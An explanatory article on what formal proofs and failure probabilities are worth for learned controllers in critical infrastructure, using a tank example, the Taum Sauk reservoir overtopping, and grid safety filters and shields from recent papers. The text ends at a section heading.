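# Formal safety guarantees and probabilistic safety assurance for AI in critical infrastructure: what each is worth when the physical model may be wrong

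## What a proof of safety says, what a probability of failure says, and where the model comes in

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure can hurt many people at once, such as power grids, water supply, nuclear reactors and chemical plants. Automatic controllers have run most of this equipment for decades, and its owners are now adding components that learn from data, hoping for lower costs, better decisions and earlier warning of faults. Before such a component can influence pumps or breakers, someone has to give reason to believe it will not cause an accident.

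A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a stated property, such as a tank never overflowing, holds for every behaviour that a model of the equipment allows. Probabilistic assurance is an argument from evidence, such as test runs and operating records, that the probability or rate of dangerous failure is below a stated figure. Engineers can use both in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment.

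Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant, whether it is a reactor or a single tank. The plant model is the set of equations or the simulator that represents the plant in a proof, a design or a test. Model error is the difference between what the plant model predicts and what the plant does. A proof is always about the plant model. Failure statistics can come from the real plant, but those gathered on a simulator depend on a plant model too.

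### Which uses of AI are at issue

Much depends on how directly the AI controls the equipment. In the least direct role, it predicts that a generator will fail or recommends a setting, and a human operator decides what to do. In set-point control, it chooses target values, such as a temperature, pressure or water level, and conventional controllers adjust the equipment to reach them. In direct control, its output goes straight to the valves, breakers or heaters.

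*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries, describes where such systems now run. Some local controllers already use small predictive models for tasks such as balancing loads or holding a known safe state. Further up the hierarchy, models look for early signs of equipment trouble and make recommendations to operators. Large language models typically stay on the business networks. CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022) describes a draft from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that also considers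 the human role, grading systems from Level 1, where people make the decisions, to Level 4, where a fully autonomous machine does.

Proofs and failure probabilities matter most when an AI system chooses set-points or controls equipment directly, because a bad output can then reach the plant without a person checking it. A system that only advises operators poses less risk, but operators who rely on it can lose the skill to run the equipment by hand.

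### A tank that cannot overflow, and then does

Take a water tank whose level must never exceed 10 m. Its safe set, the set of states that count as acceptable, is every level up to 10 m. The plant model has two lines:

- With the inlet open, the level rises by at most 0.10 m per minute.
- With the inlet shut, the level does not rise.

A controller reads the level at startup and every 5 minutes after that, and shuts the inlet at once if the reading is above 9.5 m. The inlet then stays shut at least until the next reading. If the reading is 9.5 m or below, the rule does not restrict how the controller operates the inlet.

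The proof goes from one reading to the next. Suppose the level at some reading is 10 m or less. If it is above 9.5 m, the inlet shuts and the level cannot rise before the next reading. If it is 9.5 m or less, the worst case is that the inlet stays open for the full 5 minutes, which adds at most 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 m and brings the level to at most 10 m. Either way the level stays in the safe set, at 10 m or less, up to and including the next reading, where the same reasoning applies. So a tank that starts at or below 10 m never overflows. Mathematicians call this property invariance, meaning that a system that starts in a given set never leaves it.

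A tank level of 9.8 m is in the safe set, but with the inlet open and 3 minutes until the next reading, the level could reach 10.1 m. The proof works because the controller never lets the tank get into that state. The set that stays invariant between readings is therefore smaller than the safe set, because it excludes states from which overflow is already possible. Anyone can find this smaller set by hand for a tank, but finding it for a power grid takes harder mathematics. A control barrier function is one way to describe its boundary.

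The proof holds however the controller chooses the inlet setting below 9.5 m, whether with a neural network or at random. The shut-off rule acts as a simple safety filter, a component that checks each command from another controller and changes or blocks it if it could lead out of the safe set. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) use a theorem prover to prove a finer version of the same rule, which lets the controller choose any inflow up to the remaining height divided by the time between readings. With the numbers above, that permits a rise of 0.10 m per minute at 9.5 m and 0.04 m per minute at 9.8 m, where the cruder rule shuts the inlet altogether. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer extend the method to controllers that learn by trial and error in cyber-physical systems, meaning computers coupled to machinery. The learner may pick only actions that a proof has cleared, so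 it never reaches an unsafe state as long as the equations for the plant are accurate. Fulton and Platzer insist on covering every possible disturbance, including those with a probability of only 5%, because unlikely disturbances will occur over a long enough run.

Suppose the real inlet raises the level by 0.12 m per minute, perhaps because the water company increased the supply pressure after the engineers measured the flow. The controller receives a reading of exactly 9.5 m and leaves the inlet open, as its rule allows. Five minutes later the level is 9.5 + 5 × 0.12 = 10.1 m, and water runs over the edge, although every step of the proof is still correct.

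A few trial runs could easily miss this. When the tank fills steadily at the true rate, the level rises 0.6 m between readings, so the last reading at or below 9.5 m can be anywhere between 8.9 and 9.5 m. The tank overflows only if that reading is above 9.4 m. If all values in that range are equally likely, one filling in six overflows, and five fillings in a row would produce no overflow about 40% of the time.

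To restore the proof, the engineers replace their single figure with a bound that allows for error. Suppose measurements and the dimensions of the pipe support the claim that the level never rises faster than 0.125 m per minute. The level can then rise by at most 0.625 m in 5 minutes, so the threshold has to come down to 10 − 0.625 = 9.375 m. The same argument works with the new numbers, and at the true rate of 0.12 m per minute the level peaks at 9.975 m. The operator can no longer count on 12.5 cm of storage. The proof also still depends on the bound being right, since at 0.13 m per minute the level could reach 10.025 m. Mitsch and Platzer point out more generally that no guarantee is possible if the real system may differ from the plant model without limit.

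### The two-term bound

Write U for an unsafe outcome, say an overflow at some time in the tank's working life, and A for the event that all the assumptions of the proof hold. The notation P(U | A) means the probability of U given A. Since A either holds or fails,

P(U) = P(U | A) × P(A) + P(U | not A) × P(not A).

Neither P(A) nor P(U | not A) can be larger than 1. Putting 1 in place of both can only increase the right-hand side, which gives

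P(U) ≤ P(not A) + P(U | A).

The probability of an unsafe outcome is at most P(not A), the probability that the assumptions fail, plus P(U | A), the probability of an unsafe outcome when they hold. A proof makes P(U | A) zero but does not change P(not A). If the engineers are 99% sure that the level never rises faster than 0.125 m per minute, and certain of every other assumption, the proof supports a claim that the risk of overflow is at most 1%. To claim a risk of at most one in a million, they would need to be 99.9999% sure of that limit.

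*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) starts from this equality to question calculations of very rare catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the report instead called the disaster impossible, the overall probability would still be one in a million, because the report would have shown only that P(U | A) is zero. Ord and colleagues argue that correcting a flaw is more likely to raise such an estimate than lower it, because when an estimate is already close to zero, practically any other value is higher. For a proof, the estimate is zero, so the true probability cannot be lower.

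Rushby (2009) takes the same step for software in *Software Verification and System Assurance*. Perfect software never fails, so if we assume, very conservatively, that imperfect software always fails, the probability of failure is at most the probability of imperfection. This bound becomes less conservative the more often the system is used. In the tank with the wrong inflow figure, the chance of overflow is one in six for a single filling, so the bound overstates the risk sixfold. Over twenty fillings the chance is 97%, and the bound is nearly exact. Infrastructure runs for decades, so a wrong assumption has many chances to cause a failure.

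The bound also shows that the value of a proof depends on P(not A). Suppose tests have already shown that P(U | A) is one in ten thousand. If P(not A) is one in a hundred, proving the controller correct lowers the bound only from 1.01% to 1%, which is hardly worth the effort. If P(not A) is one in a million, the same proof lowers the bound about a hundredfold.

Ord and colleagues suggest reducing P(not A) by finding a second argument for safety that does not share the original's assumptions. Another way is to check the assumptions while the plant runs. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents run-time monitors that check whether measurements still agree with a proof's assumptions. Each monitor estimates the probability that one assumption holds, and a formula combines the estimates into a single confidence in the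 guarantee. In two case studies, the combined estimate was better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

### Three gaps between a proof and the world

The event A covers many conditions, and they can fail in three places. The plant model may not match the physics. The specification, which is the property the proof establishes, may not capture the harm people care about. The code that runs may not match the design the engineers verified.

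The reservoir at Taum Sauk, in Missouri, is a real example of all three. Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage plant, which pumps water up to a hilltop basin and releases it through turbines. Early on 14 December 2005 the pumps ran until water went over the basin's wall. The *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes the resulting breach as about 200 m wide, with a peak flow of some 7,700 cubic metres per second. The reservoir emptied within 25 minutes, and the flood destroyed the home of a state park superintendent. The plant's conventional controls used no machine learning.

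The reservoir no longer matched the operator's model of it. The pipes that held the level instruments had come loose, so the instruments read lower than the actual water level. The wall had also settled by one to two feet since construction, which lowered the limit. The operator, AmerenUE, found the loose pipes in early October and lowered the shut-off point by two feet. This is the same remedy as the move from 9.5 to 9.375 m in the tank, but the margin was evidently too small, because the reservoir overtopped ten weeks later.

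Researchers who prove guarantees about such systems state little about sensors. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers. They distinguish an abstract guarantee, which holds of the model, from an operational guarantee, which holds of the deployed system, and treat assumptions as connecting the two. Of the labels they attached to the assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% sensing and perception. Li and colleagues allow that some of the missing conditions may be implicit in larger models, but nobody can test an assumption until it is stated.

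Taum Sauk's backup had the specification gap. Two sensors were meant to stop the pumps when water reached them, but both sat higher than the lowest point of the wall, so they could have met their specification while water poured over it. The tank might have the opposite problem, since a controller that shut the inlet for good would satisfy the proof but leave a town without water.

Some evidence suggests that this gap causes more accidents than the others. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports on an analysis of 34 control-system incidents by the British Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Inadequate specification was the primary cause in 44% of them, changes after commissioning in 20%, and design and implementation in 15%. The sample is small and old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) states that the analysis is unchanged from the 1995 edition, although HSE considers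 the findings still valid. Rushby, coming from aviation, also regards wrong requirements as the main source of failure in safety-critical systems.

At Taum Sauk, someone had changed the control program so that the pumps stopped only when both backup sensors were wet, which removed a layer of redundancy. A fault in how the code runs can break the tank's guarantee just as easily. If a busy processor reads the level every 6 minutes instead of every 5, an inflow of 0.10 m per minute raises the water from 9.5 to 10.1 m, even if the model has the inflow exactly right. Rushby finds the most significant gap of this kind between the most detailed description that anyone has formally analysed and the program that actually runs. Translating by hand can add mistakes, and the computer's finite precision can break a mathematical assumption. He worries much less about a faulty proof checker, and knew of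 no false theorem that had got past one and been used in a larger system.

More proof can narrow the code gap. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use "verification" for checking a design against its requirements and code against the design, and note that people can in principle do this with perfect accuracy. Validation, which means showing that the requirements really make the system safe in its environment, cannot be perfectly accurate because it depends on facts about pipes, walls and people.

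Rushby thought an assessor could justify, for small, simple safety software, a probability of about one in ten thousand that the formal statements are wrong, a similar probability that the analysis has gaps, and one in a hundred thousand that the checker is unsound. These figures are an experienced practitioner's judgements. He did not include the probability that the requirements are wrong, because he thought wrong requirements would call the whole system into question.

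### What a failure probability counts

According to HSE's *Control systems*, engineers express failure figures in two ways. For a protection system that has to act no more than once a year, they give a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails to act when needed. For systems that act more often or continuously, they give a failure rate per hour. An emergency float switch on the tank would have a probability of failure on demand. If the main controller lets the level rise too high once a year and the switch fails on one demand in a thousand, the tank overflows about once in a thousand years.

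This arithmetic suits random hardware failures. Valves wear out, records from thousands of similar valves yield a rate, and a spare valve helps as long as the same cause does not disable both. A design error can cause failure without any part wearing out. Because the tank's designers wrote 0.10 where the true value was 0.12, every tank of that design overflows in the same circumstances, and a duplicate controller with the same threshold does not help. Rushby calls this systematic failure. The failure is certain whenever circumstances activate the fault, so the only probability is that of the circumstances, which for this tank arose in one filling in six.

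Variability and lack of knowledge also need separate treatment. The pressure in the supply pipe changes from hour to hour, and no amount of study would let an operator predict its exact value next Tuesday at noon. The fastest rise the pipe can cause is a fixed number that the engineers don't know, and a week of measurements would narrow it down. Rushby calls the first uncertainty "in the world" and the second uncertainty "about the world"; the technical terms are aleatory and epistemic. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) treats the two separately when assessing protection systems that have a backup.

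P(not A) is largely epistemic. Either 0.125 m per minute is a true upper bound or it is not, and the 99% describes the strength of the engineers' evidence that it is. It does not mean that one tank in a hundred will overflow. If a utility builds a thousand identical tanks using the same bound, they are most likely all safe, but there is a 1% chance that the guarantee is void for every one of them.

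Testing can supply this evidence only up to a point. Rushby estimates that the lowest software failure rate testers can feasibly measure is around one in ten thousand. Catastrophic failures in aviation must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and he cites an estimate that the necessary testing would take 114,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb that, with no other information, a system that has run for some number of hours without failure has a roughly even chance of running for the same number again without failure. Aircraft makers can meet the aviation requirement because they understand their designs almost completely before they test them. Engineers mostly can't do this with learned components, because the behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights and nobody can explain why those weights are right. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore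 recommend trusting the learned part as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can fully understand, such as the shut-off rule for the tank.

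## Safety filters for power grids, one with a proof and one with a simulator

A power grid stores almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. When consumption is higher, the missing energy comes out of the spinning generators, and they slow down. The generators on a grid normally turn in step, so operators can tell from the frequency of the alternating current (50 Hz in Europe, 60 Hz in North America) whether generation matches consumption. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) defines the safe set as a frequency within 0.5 Hz of nominal and a voltage within 5% of nominal. Outside this set, protective relays can disconnect equipment, which disturbs the grid further and can lead to a blackout.

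Engineers mostly check grid controllers by simulating a handful of faults, which leaves the other cases untested. Albustami and colleagues offer a safety filter with a proof, plus a calculation that covers a range of loads at once. The filter fits around any existing controller, and their theory allows that controller to be a neural network. The filter in Malik's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) relies on a simulator instead of a proof. It simulates each action of a learned controller just before the controller takes it, and blocks the action if the simulation predicts an overload.

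### A barrier for a single generator

Take a grid small enough to treat as one generator running at 50 Hz, with an inertia constant of 4 s. This means that the energy in the rotating parts could supply the generator's rated power for 4 seconds. Engineers express power "per unit", here as a fraction of that rating. Let x be the deviation from 50 Hz, and let p be generation minus consumption, per unit, so that a deficit makes p negative. Rotational energy grows with the square of the speed, and for small deviations this gives

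dx/dt = 50 ÷ (2 × 4) × p = 6.25 p

in hertz per second. A deficit of 0.10 per unit pulls the frequency down by 0.625 Hz every second. Unless something responds, it passes a limit of 0.5 Hz after 0.8 s.

A control barrier function, h, is non-negative exactly on the safe set. For this grid h = 0.25 − x² will do, since it is positive while the deviation is below 0.5 Hz, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter enforces the condition

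dh/dt ≥ −α h,

where α is a positive constant that the designer picks. If h falls as fast as this allows, it decays exponentially, as h(0) × e^(−αt), and never reaches zero. Far from the limit h is large and the controller has a lot of freedom. At the limit h is zero and may not fall any further. As long as the condition holds, then, a grid that starts in the safe set stays there, which is invariance. In the definition that Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, use, h only counts as a control barrier function if some available command satisfies the condition at every state.

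If α is 1 per second and the frequency is 0.4 Hz low, then h = 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, and dh/dt = −2x × dx/dt = 0.8 × 6.25p = 5p. The condition becomes 5p ≥ −0.09, so the filter permits a deficit of at most 0.018 per unit. The limit would be 0.084 per unit if the frequency were 0.2 Hz low, and zero if it were 0.5 Hz low.

Suppose a learned controller now tries to charge a large battery, which would bring the deficit to 0.05. The filter cuts the charging by 0.032, the smallest change that satisfies the condition. If the charging can be cut by only 0.02, the deficit is still 0.03 and h falls at 0.15 per second, faster than the 0.09 the condition allows. Control engineers call the difference of 0.06 slack. A filter that needs slack still comes as close as it can to meeting the condition, but the guarantee no longer holds.

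An error in the measured power balance is worse for the filter than an error in the inertia constant. If the real inertia constant is 3 s, the frequency responds a third faster than the filter's model predicts, but the filter still allows no deficit at the limit, so the frequency cannot cross it. If the real deficit is always 0.002 per unit larger than the measured one, the filter accepts a measured balance of zero at the limit while the frequency is still falling. If the controller keeps requesting the largest deficit the filter allows, the frequency settles about 0.513 Hz below nominal. A designer who has a trustworthy bound on the size of such errors can add a margin for them to the barrier condition.

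### From one generator to a network

A full grid model needs many generators, and also the voltage at each bus, which is a point where lines, generators and loads connect. Albustami and colleagues write it in two lines:

dm/dt = f(m, n, u, w)

0 = g(m, n, u, w)

Here m is the state of the machines and their controllers, such as rotor speeds; n is the network quantities, such as bus voltages; u is the commands the filter can change; and w is the loads. The first line contains differential equations, because a heavy rotor takes time to change speed. The second contains algebraic equations, the most important of which require the power flowing into each bus to equal the power out at every instant.

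Earlier barrier methods for grids usually eliminated the second line and the voltages with it. Keeping it lets the filter protect a bus voltage v directly, with h = (v − 0.95)(1.05 − v). Albustami and colleagues find how fast a voltage is changing by differentiating the second line. Once the rates of change of the machines and loads are known, only one set of voltage rates keeps every bus in balance.

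In the one-generator example the filter changed the power balance immediately, but a command to a power station must pass through a governor and a turbine before it affects the frequency. Suppose generation can rise by only 0.01 per unit each second. If the frequency is already 0.4 Hz low and the deficit is 0.05 per unit, the frequency will pass the limit in a third of a second whatever the filter commands, so the filter has to act earlier.

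The solution is to apply the barrier idea repeatedly. Define ψ₁ = dh/dt + α₁h, so that the original condition is ψ₁ ≥ 0. If the commands have no immediate effect on dh/dt, the filter instead requires ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + α₂ψ₁ ≥ 0, and it repeats this step until the commands directly affect the condition. The number of differentiations this takes is the relative degree. For frequency, it was 3 in both of the grids that Albustami and colleagues studied. For voltage, it was 4 in one grid and 5 in the other, where the exciters, which control generator voltage, were of a slower type.

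At each time step the filter then solves an optimisation problem. It looks for the commands u that minimise

|u − u₀|² + κ|ξ|²,

where u₀ is what the existing controller asked for, ξ is the slack and κ sets how heavily slack counts. The commands have to stay within the equipment's limits and satisfy one barrier inequality for each frequency or voltage under protection, except where slack relaxes it. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that a computer usually solves here in well under a millisecond.

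### What the invariance theorem assumes

The main theorem establishes that h stays non-negative for a given period, under these assumptions:

- The two lines of equations describe the grid, and the filter knows the current state, the loads and several of the loads' time derivatives.
- The algebraic equations have a unique solution for the network quantities near the operating point, which can fail close to a voltage collapse.
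- The functions f and g are smooth enough to differentiate repeatedly.
- The loads also change smoothly, and known bounds apply to their size and to each derivative up to the relative degree.
- The commands enter the differential equations linearly and the algebraic equations not at all.
- The relative degree is the same throughout the region in question.
- At every state in the protected set, some command within the equipment's limits satisfies the barrier inequality, even for the worst permitted value of the highest load derivative.
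- The filter applies such a command at practically every instant, without slack.
- At the start the algebraic equations hold, and h and the intermediate functions such as ψ₁ are non-negative. Any steady state within the limits qualifies.
- The grid stays in the region where all this is true.

Some of these are easy to arrange. The simulator's controllers feed commands into algebraic equations, so Albustami and colleagues add a stage that smooths each command over 0.02 to 0.05 s. A real installation would also need this stage. They checked the relative degree at 30 random points within 5% of the operating point, which does not prove that it holds throughout the region. Their filter recalculates its commands every 0.02 s and holds them constant in between. They prove a separate bound for this case, in which the possible overshoot shrinks in proportion to the interval.

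The assumption that f and g are smooth is harder to defend. Real grids contain limiters, which stop a device from exceeding a maximum, and deadbands, within which a controller ignores small deviations. Albustami and colleagues exclude both, along with other switching behaviour, and designed their test scenarios to avoid them. They treat the sudden loss of a generator as two smooth periods with a switch between them. But the theorem is least likely to apply when operators most need it, because large disturbances push equipment to its limits.

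The filter also needs a lot of information. A voltage filter of relative degree 5 needs four derivatives of the loads. Taking even one derivative of a measured frequency can amplify noise, according to *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026), which describes barrier filters for grid frequency as a potential research direction. Whether a suitable command exists is an open problem well beyond power grids. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026), a survey of learning controllers, lists it as a main unsolved difficulty for filters that enforce hard limits.

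### What the filter did in simulation

Albustami and colleagues tested the filter on two standard networks, the four-generator Kundur two-area system and the ten-generator IEEE 39-bus system, which models the New England grid. They ran both in ANDES, an open-source grid simulator, using its ordinary exciters and governors as the existing controllers. No test used a learned controller. The table converts the barrier values they report into the largest deviation from the nominal frequency, taken to be 60 Hz.

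| Network and quantity | Disturbance | Limit | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kundur, voltage | Load rises 5% in 0.2 s | 5% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| Kundur, voltage and frequency together | Load rises 5% in 0.2 s | 5% (voltage) | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Kundur, frequency | Loss of a generator | 0.5 Hz | 0.66 Hz | 0.62 Hz |
| 39-bus, frequency | Loss of a generator | 0.5 Hz | 0.25 Hz | 0.09 Hz |
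| 39-bus, voltage | Load rises 15% in 1 s | 5% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| 39-bus, voltage | Load rises 20% in 2 s | 5% | Collapse after 2.61 s | 9.1% |

The filter prevented a voltage collapse in the most severe test and roughly halved the deviation when load rose by 15%. The grid still left the safe set in both of those tests, and when the Kundur system lost a generator, because no command within the permitted range was strong enough to keep it inside.

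The filter used slack in five of the six tests. In the sixth, the frequency test on the 39-bus system, the generators' own governors were enough and the filter never intervened. The invariance theorem requires zero slack, so it did not cover any test in which the filter intervened. A weaker theorem does apply, and it guarantees that h falls below zero by at most the largest slack divided by the product of the α constants.

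Two of the comparisons are also odd. The load rise is supposedly the same in both Kundur voltage tests, yet without the filter the voltage deviated by 4.3% in one and 9.5% in the other. And if the filter never intervened in the 39-bus frequency test, the runs with and without it should have been identical, but the reported margins differ. The broad pattern probably still holds, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

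In the tests, the filter protected only part of each network. The definition of safety covers the voltage at every bus, but the filter can control voltage only where there is a generator to adjust, and it cannot protect a bus that starts outside the band. On the 39-bus system, these limits left only seven buses with voltage protection. A customer connected elsewhere could have received a voltage outside the band while every barrier value was positive, which is a specification gap like the one at Taum Sauk.

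Computing time averaged an acceptable 0.1 to 15 milliseconds for each 20-millisecond step. But in all four tests that involved voltage, the slowest step took more than 20 milliseconds to compute, and in the most severe test it took 87. The slow steps occurred during the most nonlinear part of the disturbance. Albustami and colleagues consider these delays tolerable for a supervisor without strict deadlines. Where deadlines are strict, they would want a faster implementation or a rule for holding commands.

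### What the reachability analysis certified

A simulation follows one possible course of events, while reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the plant model can reach from given starting states and disturbances. For example, if the tank's level is between 9.0 and 9.4 m, its inflow is at most 0.10 m per minute, and the inlet may be open or shut for the next 5 minutes, the level ends up between 9.0 and 9.9 m. This whole range is below 10 m, so no combination of starting level and inlet setting causes an overflow.

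A grid has dozens of state variables that affect one another, so a separate range for each would quickly become too wide to be useful. Albustami and colleagues instead use zonotopes, many-sided symmetrical shapes that a computer can store as a centre and a list of directions. At each step, their program approximates the grid equations by linear ones around the centre and moves the whole shape forward. It then enlarges the shape enough to contain the approximation error, and simplifies it when the list of directions gets too long. If the shapes never touch an unsafe state, the plant model cannot reach one. If they touch one, the analysis is inconclusive, because they may do so only as a result of the enlargement.

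The range of loads in the theorem turned out to be too broad for this calculation. The theorem only bounds the loads' derivatives, and a load that held the largest permitted fourth derivative for 1.5 s would grow to about 4,000 times normal. Albustami and colleagues therefore narrowed the analysis to loads that stay within 1% of a forecast. They report two certificates:

- On the Kundur system, when the load rises 2% in 0.4 s, all four generator voltages stay within 5% of nominal for 1.5 s, with at least 1.3 percentage points to spare.
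- On the 39-bus system, when the load rises 2% in 0.8 s, all ten generator speeds stay within 0.5 Hz of nominal for 2.5 s, with at least 0.4 Hz to spare.

Fifty random simulations of each case stayed inside the computed shapes, as they should if the program is correct.

These disturbances are much milder than those in the simulations, and the certificates don't rely on the barrier condition. The program can represent the filter in two ways, both mathematically sound. It can assume that the filter never intervenes, in which case a certificate means that the grid's ordinary controls are enough. Or it can let the commands take any value within their limits, in which case a certificate would hold even for commands chosen at random. So the certified cases are ones in which the grid did not need the filter. In the cases where it did, the filter reached the limits on its commands, and neither the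 invariance theorem nor a certificate applied.

The second certificate took about 8 minutes to compute, which is fine for work done in advance. The size of the network is a bigger obstacle. Before the analysis can start, a program has to solve the network equations symbolically, which took seconds for the Kundur system and minutes for the 39-bus system. It did not finish in any practical time for a 140-bus network, and a national transmission grid can have thousands of buses.

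### A learned agent with a one-step check

Malik works on a slower problem, keeping transmission lines below their thermal limits. Lines heat up as they carry more power. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing the grid's layout, for example by disconnecting another line so that power takes a different route. Malik used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards, to train a neural network to choose these changes. At each step the neural network either does nothing or disconnects one line.

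Before the agent disconnects a line, a shield simulates the next step. If any line would carry more than 98% of its limit, the shield blocks the action and the agent does nothing. Malik calls safety with this shield "a runtime invariant, independent of policy quality or training distribution". Malik also built a two-level version, in which a high-level policy picks a goal for the network's layout and a lower level carries it out.

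All the tests ran in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator built mainly for competitions in automated grid operation. Each run lasted 200 steps unless the grid collapsed first. Malik trained the agents on a grid with 14 substations and later moved them to a larger one without retraining. The peak loading in the table is the highest fraction of its limit that any line carried, averaged over the runs.

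| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Agent, no shield | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| Normal operation | Agent with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
| Normal operation | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | – |
| Loss of a line | Agent, no shield | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Loss of a line | Agent with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Loss of a line | Two-level agent with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
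| Larger grid | Agent, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid | Two-level agent, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Two-level agent with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The shield improved survival in normal operation and tripled it after the loss of a line. But safety still depended on the agent, since random actions under the shield lasted only about half of the 200 steps. After the loss of a line, the shielded agent's peak loading averaged 14% over the limit. Vetoing harmful actions can't stop an overload that develops while the agent is doing nothing.

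With the shield, the two-level agent survived all 20 runs after the loss of a line, and the shield vetoed an action in only about one run in four. The success therefore seems to be due mostly to the agent, though it's hard to be sure because Malik gives no result for the two-level agent without the shield in this test. Even if the true chance of failure were 14% per run, 20 successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. In a test on another unfamiliar grid, the full system averaged 190.2 steps, so it too failed to complete some runs.

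The test on the larger grid was too easy to separate the designs. All four controllers survived to the end, including the plain agent with no shield, whose peak loading was within 0.01 of the full system's. Malik at one point describes this grid as having 118 buses, but according to Grid2Op's *Available environments*, it has 36 substations and 59 lines, and "large" in its name refers to the amount of data. At 5 minutes per step, a full run covers less than 17 hours of operation.

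### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

For the tank, checking one step ahead was enough for a proof because the controller can shut the inlet at any reading, which always stops the level from rising. Every state the check accepts therefore has a safe action available.

Malik's shield falls back on doing nothing, which is not always safe on a power grid. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, share a load of 195 MW equally. The agent proposes to disconnect one, perhaps to relieve another part of the network. The two remaining lines would carry 97.5 MW each, which is under the shield's 98% threshold, so the shield accepts. At the next step demand rises by 4%, and each line carries 101.4 MW. The agent can now do nothing, which leaves both lines overloaded, or disconnect another line, which makes matters worse. By default, Grid2Op lets a line exceed its limit for two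 steps, then disconnects it and keeps it out of service for ten. Both lines trip and the area loses its supply, even though every action passed the shield's check.

To rule this out, the shield would have to accept only states from which some sequence of actions keeps the grid safe indefinitely. These states are the grid's version of the smaller invariant set inside the tank's safe set, and finding them is much harder than simulating a step. Simulating further ahead catches more of these traps, but the simulation can still end in a state from which an overload is unavoidable. The proof needs a known safe action at the end of the look-ahead, however long it is.

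The simulation also depends on a load forecast. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* shows how an agent can allow for forecast error by repeating the prediction with demand raised in small steps up to 10% and preferring the action that withstands the largest increase. In the three-line example, a check with demand 4% higher would have rejected the disconnection. Other simplifications are easier to overlook. Grid2Op's standard function for trying out an action does not check whether the rules allow it. A separate prediction tool leaves out the automatic disconnection of overloaded lines, so an agent relying on it would not predict the automatic disconnection that ends the example.

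### Testing a filter in its own model

Albustami and colleagues took the equations in their filter directly from ANDES and then tested it there. Malik's shield makes its predictions with Grid2Op, which also simulates what happens next. These tests showed that the permitted commands were too weak for a 15% rise in load, that some calculations took too long, and that a one-step check let grids collapse. Such tests can also expose programming mistakes and, in Malik's case, the effect of wrong load forecasts.

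Simulator tests cannot reveal an error in equations shared by the filter and the test. If engineers had tested the tank's controller in a simulator with an inflow of 0.10 m per minute, the tank would never have overflowed in any number of fillings, because the simulator and the controller would have used the same wrong number. In the two-term bound, such a test provides evidence about P(U | A), the chance of an accident when the assumptions hold, and about assumptions concerning the filter itself, such as whether it is fast enough. It provides no evidence about the part of P(not A) that comes from the plant model.

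Testing in a different model from the one used for the design is a partial remedy. Grid2Op makes one version of this easy, since users can develop a controller with a fast, approximate solver and then switch to a more accurate one. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese went further with their filters for inverters, the electronics that connect solar farms and batteries to the grid. Each filter uses only the frequency measured at its own inverter and that frequency's rate of change. They designed the filters with a simplified model in which an inverter delivers the requested power instantly. In that model, they proved invariance for an ideal filter that knows the state of the whole grid, and bounded how far the local filters can depart from it. They then tested the local filters in a much more detailed model of the 39-bus system, which includes the inverters' internal controls and the electromagnetic behaviour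 of the lines.

With the filters set to respond quickly, the inverters' frequency stayed within 0.07 Hz of nominal in both models after sudden load increases totalling 525 MW. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese then slowed the filters down. Neither model showed a violation while the filters' time constant, a measure of their lag, was below about 0.012 s. Beyond that, violations appeared earlier and grew faster in the detailed model. An engineer with only the simplified model could therefore have chosen a setting that looked safe but failed in the detailed one. The invariance proof also assumed that the inverters could deliver unlimited power. When Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese capped each inverter's extra power in another test of the detailed model, the frequency at one bus fell below the limit.

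The second model was useful because it included things the first left out. Comparing the two models cannot reveal errors in the assumptions they share. For example, both assume that each load draws a fixed amount of power whatever its voltage, but an electric heater draws less when the voltage drops. If this voltage effect matters for frequency, neither model would show it, and engineers would have to find out from recordings of real disturbances.

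## How well models of real power grids have matched events

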